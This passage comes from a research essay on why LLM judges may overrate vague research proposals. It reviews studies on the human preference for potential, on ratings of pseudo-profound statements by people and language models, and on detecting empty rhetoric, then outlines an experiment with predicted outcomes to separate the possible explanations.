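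*The Preference for Potential* (Tormala, Jia and Norton, 2012) reports eight experiments in which potential often appealed to people more than the same level of achievement. In one, 75 students said what they would pay a basketball player in his sixth professional season. Some saw statistics for his first five seasons presented as his record, and the others saw the same numbers presented as projections for a new player. The average offers were $4.26 million for the player with the record and $5.25 million for the one with the projections.

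The students may have hoped that the new player would exceed the projections, a form of best-case reading. In another experiment, researchers tried to rule this out by asking participants what they liked now instead of who would succeed later. Participants saw two paintings, one by an artist who had won a prize and the other by an artist who critics thought could win it. Of the 46 people who saw this version, 65% mostly favoured the artist with potential. When the prizewinner had won four prizes, the share was 57%, which is statistically indistinguishable from an even split.

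Tormala and colleagues argue that uncertainty makes people curious, so they pay more attention to what they read next. That attention should help the person being judged only if what follows is convincing. The researchers tested this with a letter recommending a student for graduate school. The letter praised either the student's potential or his achievements, then gave either strong or weak support. With strong support, such as a place in the top 5% of the class, readers rated the student somewhat higher when the letter praised his potential (p = 0.055). With weak support, such as a place in the top 30%, praising his potential had no advantage over praising his achievements.

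This makes the findings a poor match for specificity bias. "Could win the prize" is just as specific as "has won the prize", so the experiments varied certainty rather than vagueness. A vague proposal also resembles the letter with weak support, because it gives the reader little reason to believe its promise. A language model processes the whole text whether or not the opening is intriguing, so the explanation based on readers' attention may not apply to it.

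The preference seems fairly robust in people. Sun, Xu and colleagues found it again across 17 studies in China with 1,128 participants, reported in *A Cross-Cultural Perspective on the Preference for Potential Effect*. They traced part of it to a belief that the job applicant with potential was younger. That belief has no obvious equivalent for a research plan.

### Relying on wording because nothing else is available

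A judge that sees only a proposal can't run the experiment and often can't look anything up, so it has to rely on the text and what it learned in training. If it learned nothing relevant, it may base its score on tone and vocabulary. If this explanation is right, access to sources should reduce the bias, and the bias should be worst in the fields where the judge learned least.

This explanation doesn't predict which wording the judge will favour. A judge that can't check a description could favour either a broad vision or invented numbers, and experiments on concreteness bias have found a preference for invented numbers. The explanation predicts a preference for vague text only with a further assumption, such as that the judge has learned to favour breadth.

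Access to evidence hasn't reliably helped judges either. GPT-4o accepted invented details about images it could have checked, and Li and Chen's search seems to have helped the vaguer claims.

A judge also needs less outside information to spot vagueness than to check facts. It can tell from the text alone that a proposal names no dataset, but not whether a dataset has 1,300 problems. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) gave the model o3-mini detailed definitions of several kinds of empty or misleading rhetoric and asked it to label examples. The model matched the majority of human readers 70% to 90% of the time, even though the readers agreed only slightly with one another. It matched them every time on examples where at least 80% of the readers agreed.

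So at least one model could recognise such rhetoric when told what to look for. A judge may be just as able to notice vagueness but still give it little weight in an overall score, as Sinhahajari and colleagues' judges did with narrowness.

### Statements that only sound profound

Researchers have also studied how people and models respond to statements with almost no content. In the first study of *On the reception and detection of pseudo-profound bullshit* (Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues, 2015), 279 students rated the profundity of ten computer-generated sentences that put impressive words in a grammatical order, such as "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena". The average rating was 2.6 on a scale from 1 ("not at all profound") to 5 ("very profound"), which falls between "somewhat profound" (2) and "fairly profound" (3).

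Pennycook and colleagues suggest two causes. Some people may be inclined to treat any statement as meaningful. Others may fail to notice that a statement is vague and mistake their own confusion for depth. Students who scored higher on tests of reflective thinking and vocabulary rated the sentences lower (correlations of −0.33 and −0.37), which suggests that thinking about the meaning helps people notice vagueness.

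A judge that is generous in general will overrate every statement, while one that can't detect vagueness will overrate the empty ones in particular. A judge's ratings can therefore help show which cause applies.

Herrera-Berg, Vergara Browne and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are biased to overestimate profoundness*, gave the same task to GPT-4 and several smaller models, all now obsolete. GPT-4 rated the empty sentences 3.70 on average, compared with 2.56 for people. But it overrated mundane and motivational statements by a similar amount, so it seems to overrate statements in general. Two versions of Llama 2 also overrated all the types, but the empty sentences most. Flan-T5 and Vicuna overrated only the empty sentences. Tk-Instruct gave everything low ratings, including the motivational statements.

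The researchers treat 3 as the line between profound and not profound, and conclude that people recognised the sentences as empty while most models didn't. The labels on the scale don't support this, because 2 already means "somewhat profound". People also overrated the sentences, though less than GPT-4 did.

Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step did not change its ratings of the empty sentences. Showing it one or three rated examples brought those ratings down to about the human level and left its ratings of the other statements unchanged. Its original ratings may therefore have come more from misunderstanding the scale than from being unable to recognise empty language.

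One comparison bears on whether preference training causes the bias. The version of Llama 2 trained with human feedback rated every type of statement higher than the version without it. This fits the idea that preference training makes models more generous, but the comparison covers only two models, and the higher ratings weren't limited to empty statements.

A later student project, *Can AI Be Profound?* (Thomas, 2026), found a related effect inside Llama 3. Thomas gave the model 600 statements, which were literary quotations, pseudo-profound sentences and mundane observations. The model's internal representations differed mainly by how abstract or tangible the words were, so the quotations and the pseudo-profound sentences were close together. The three types were harder to separate in the version trained with human feedback.

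Thomas concludes that the model has learned what profundity sounds like without learning what it is. However, a classifier could identify the type of statement from the model's representations with 98% accuracy, so the representations did distinguish the types, even if that wasn't the most prominent difference. The classifier may also have relied on style, since writers produced the quotations and a program produced the fakes. The project didn't ask the model to rate anything, so it can't show whether the overlap would affect a judge's scores. A claim can also use tangible words and still be vague, as in "the plant needs care."

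### An experiment to separate the explanations

An experiment could separate most of these explanations by replacing the vague phrases in a proposal, one at a time, with details of about the same length. It could start with the earlier proposal that promised to test "a suitable set of benchmark problems". Each added detail could be correct, such as the name of a real dataset that suits the purpose, or incorrect, such as the name of a dataset that doesn't exist or has too few problems to measure the expected gain.

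The judge would score every version twice, once with only the text and once with reference material that shows whether the details are right. Each explanation predicts a different pattern:

| Explanation | A correct detail | An incorrect detail | With reference material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned preference for vagueness | Lowers the score | Lowers it about as much | Little change |
| Fault-finding | Lowers the score if the judge suspects a fault | Lowers it more | Incorrect details cost more and correct ones less |
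| Best-case reading | Lowers the score if it rules out the project the judge imagined | Same as for a correct detail, unless the judge notices the error | Incorrect details cost more |
| Scope taken for importance | No change | No change | Little change |
| No means of checking | Same effect as an incorrect detail | Same effect as a correct detail | Correct details raise the score and incorrect ones lower it |

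Each proposal would need 12 texts: the original, ten versions that each include one of five details in either its correct or incorrect form, and one version with all five correct details. Scoring these under both conditions would take 24 scores per proposal, or 4,800 for 200 proposals. This would be cheap with an LLM judge, but it would be expensive to have experts score a sample of the same texts to show how much each detail ought to matter.

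Some explanations would need further tests. Researchers could look for a learned preference by comparing a model before and after preference training. They could test the effect of scope by raising the promised improvement from 5 points to 15 without changing the rest of the plan. They could test for best-case reading by having the judge write out three possible projects before it scores the vague proposal.

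A fall in score after a correct detail is added isn't a bias in itself, because the detail may reveal that the project is worse than the reader had reason to expect. In the earlier example with three equally likely projects, a reader should lower their score from 4.7 to 3 on learning that the project is the one worth 3 points, and raise it to 9 on learning that it is the best one.

Over all the possible projects, these changes should cancel out. A judge's score for a vague description should therefore equal the average of its scores for the concrete projects that fit it, weighted by how likely each one is. If the three projects are equally likely and a judge gives them 9, 3 and 2 but gives the vague description 7, it has overrated the description by 2.3 points relative to its own scores. Researchers could run this test without expert ratings, although they would need a defensible way to choose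 the projects and their probabilities. They could, for example, collect finished projects and write a vague description that fits several of them equally well.
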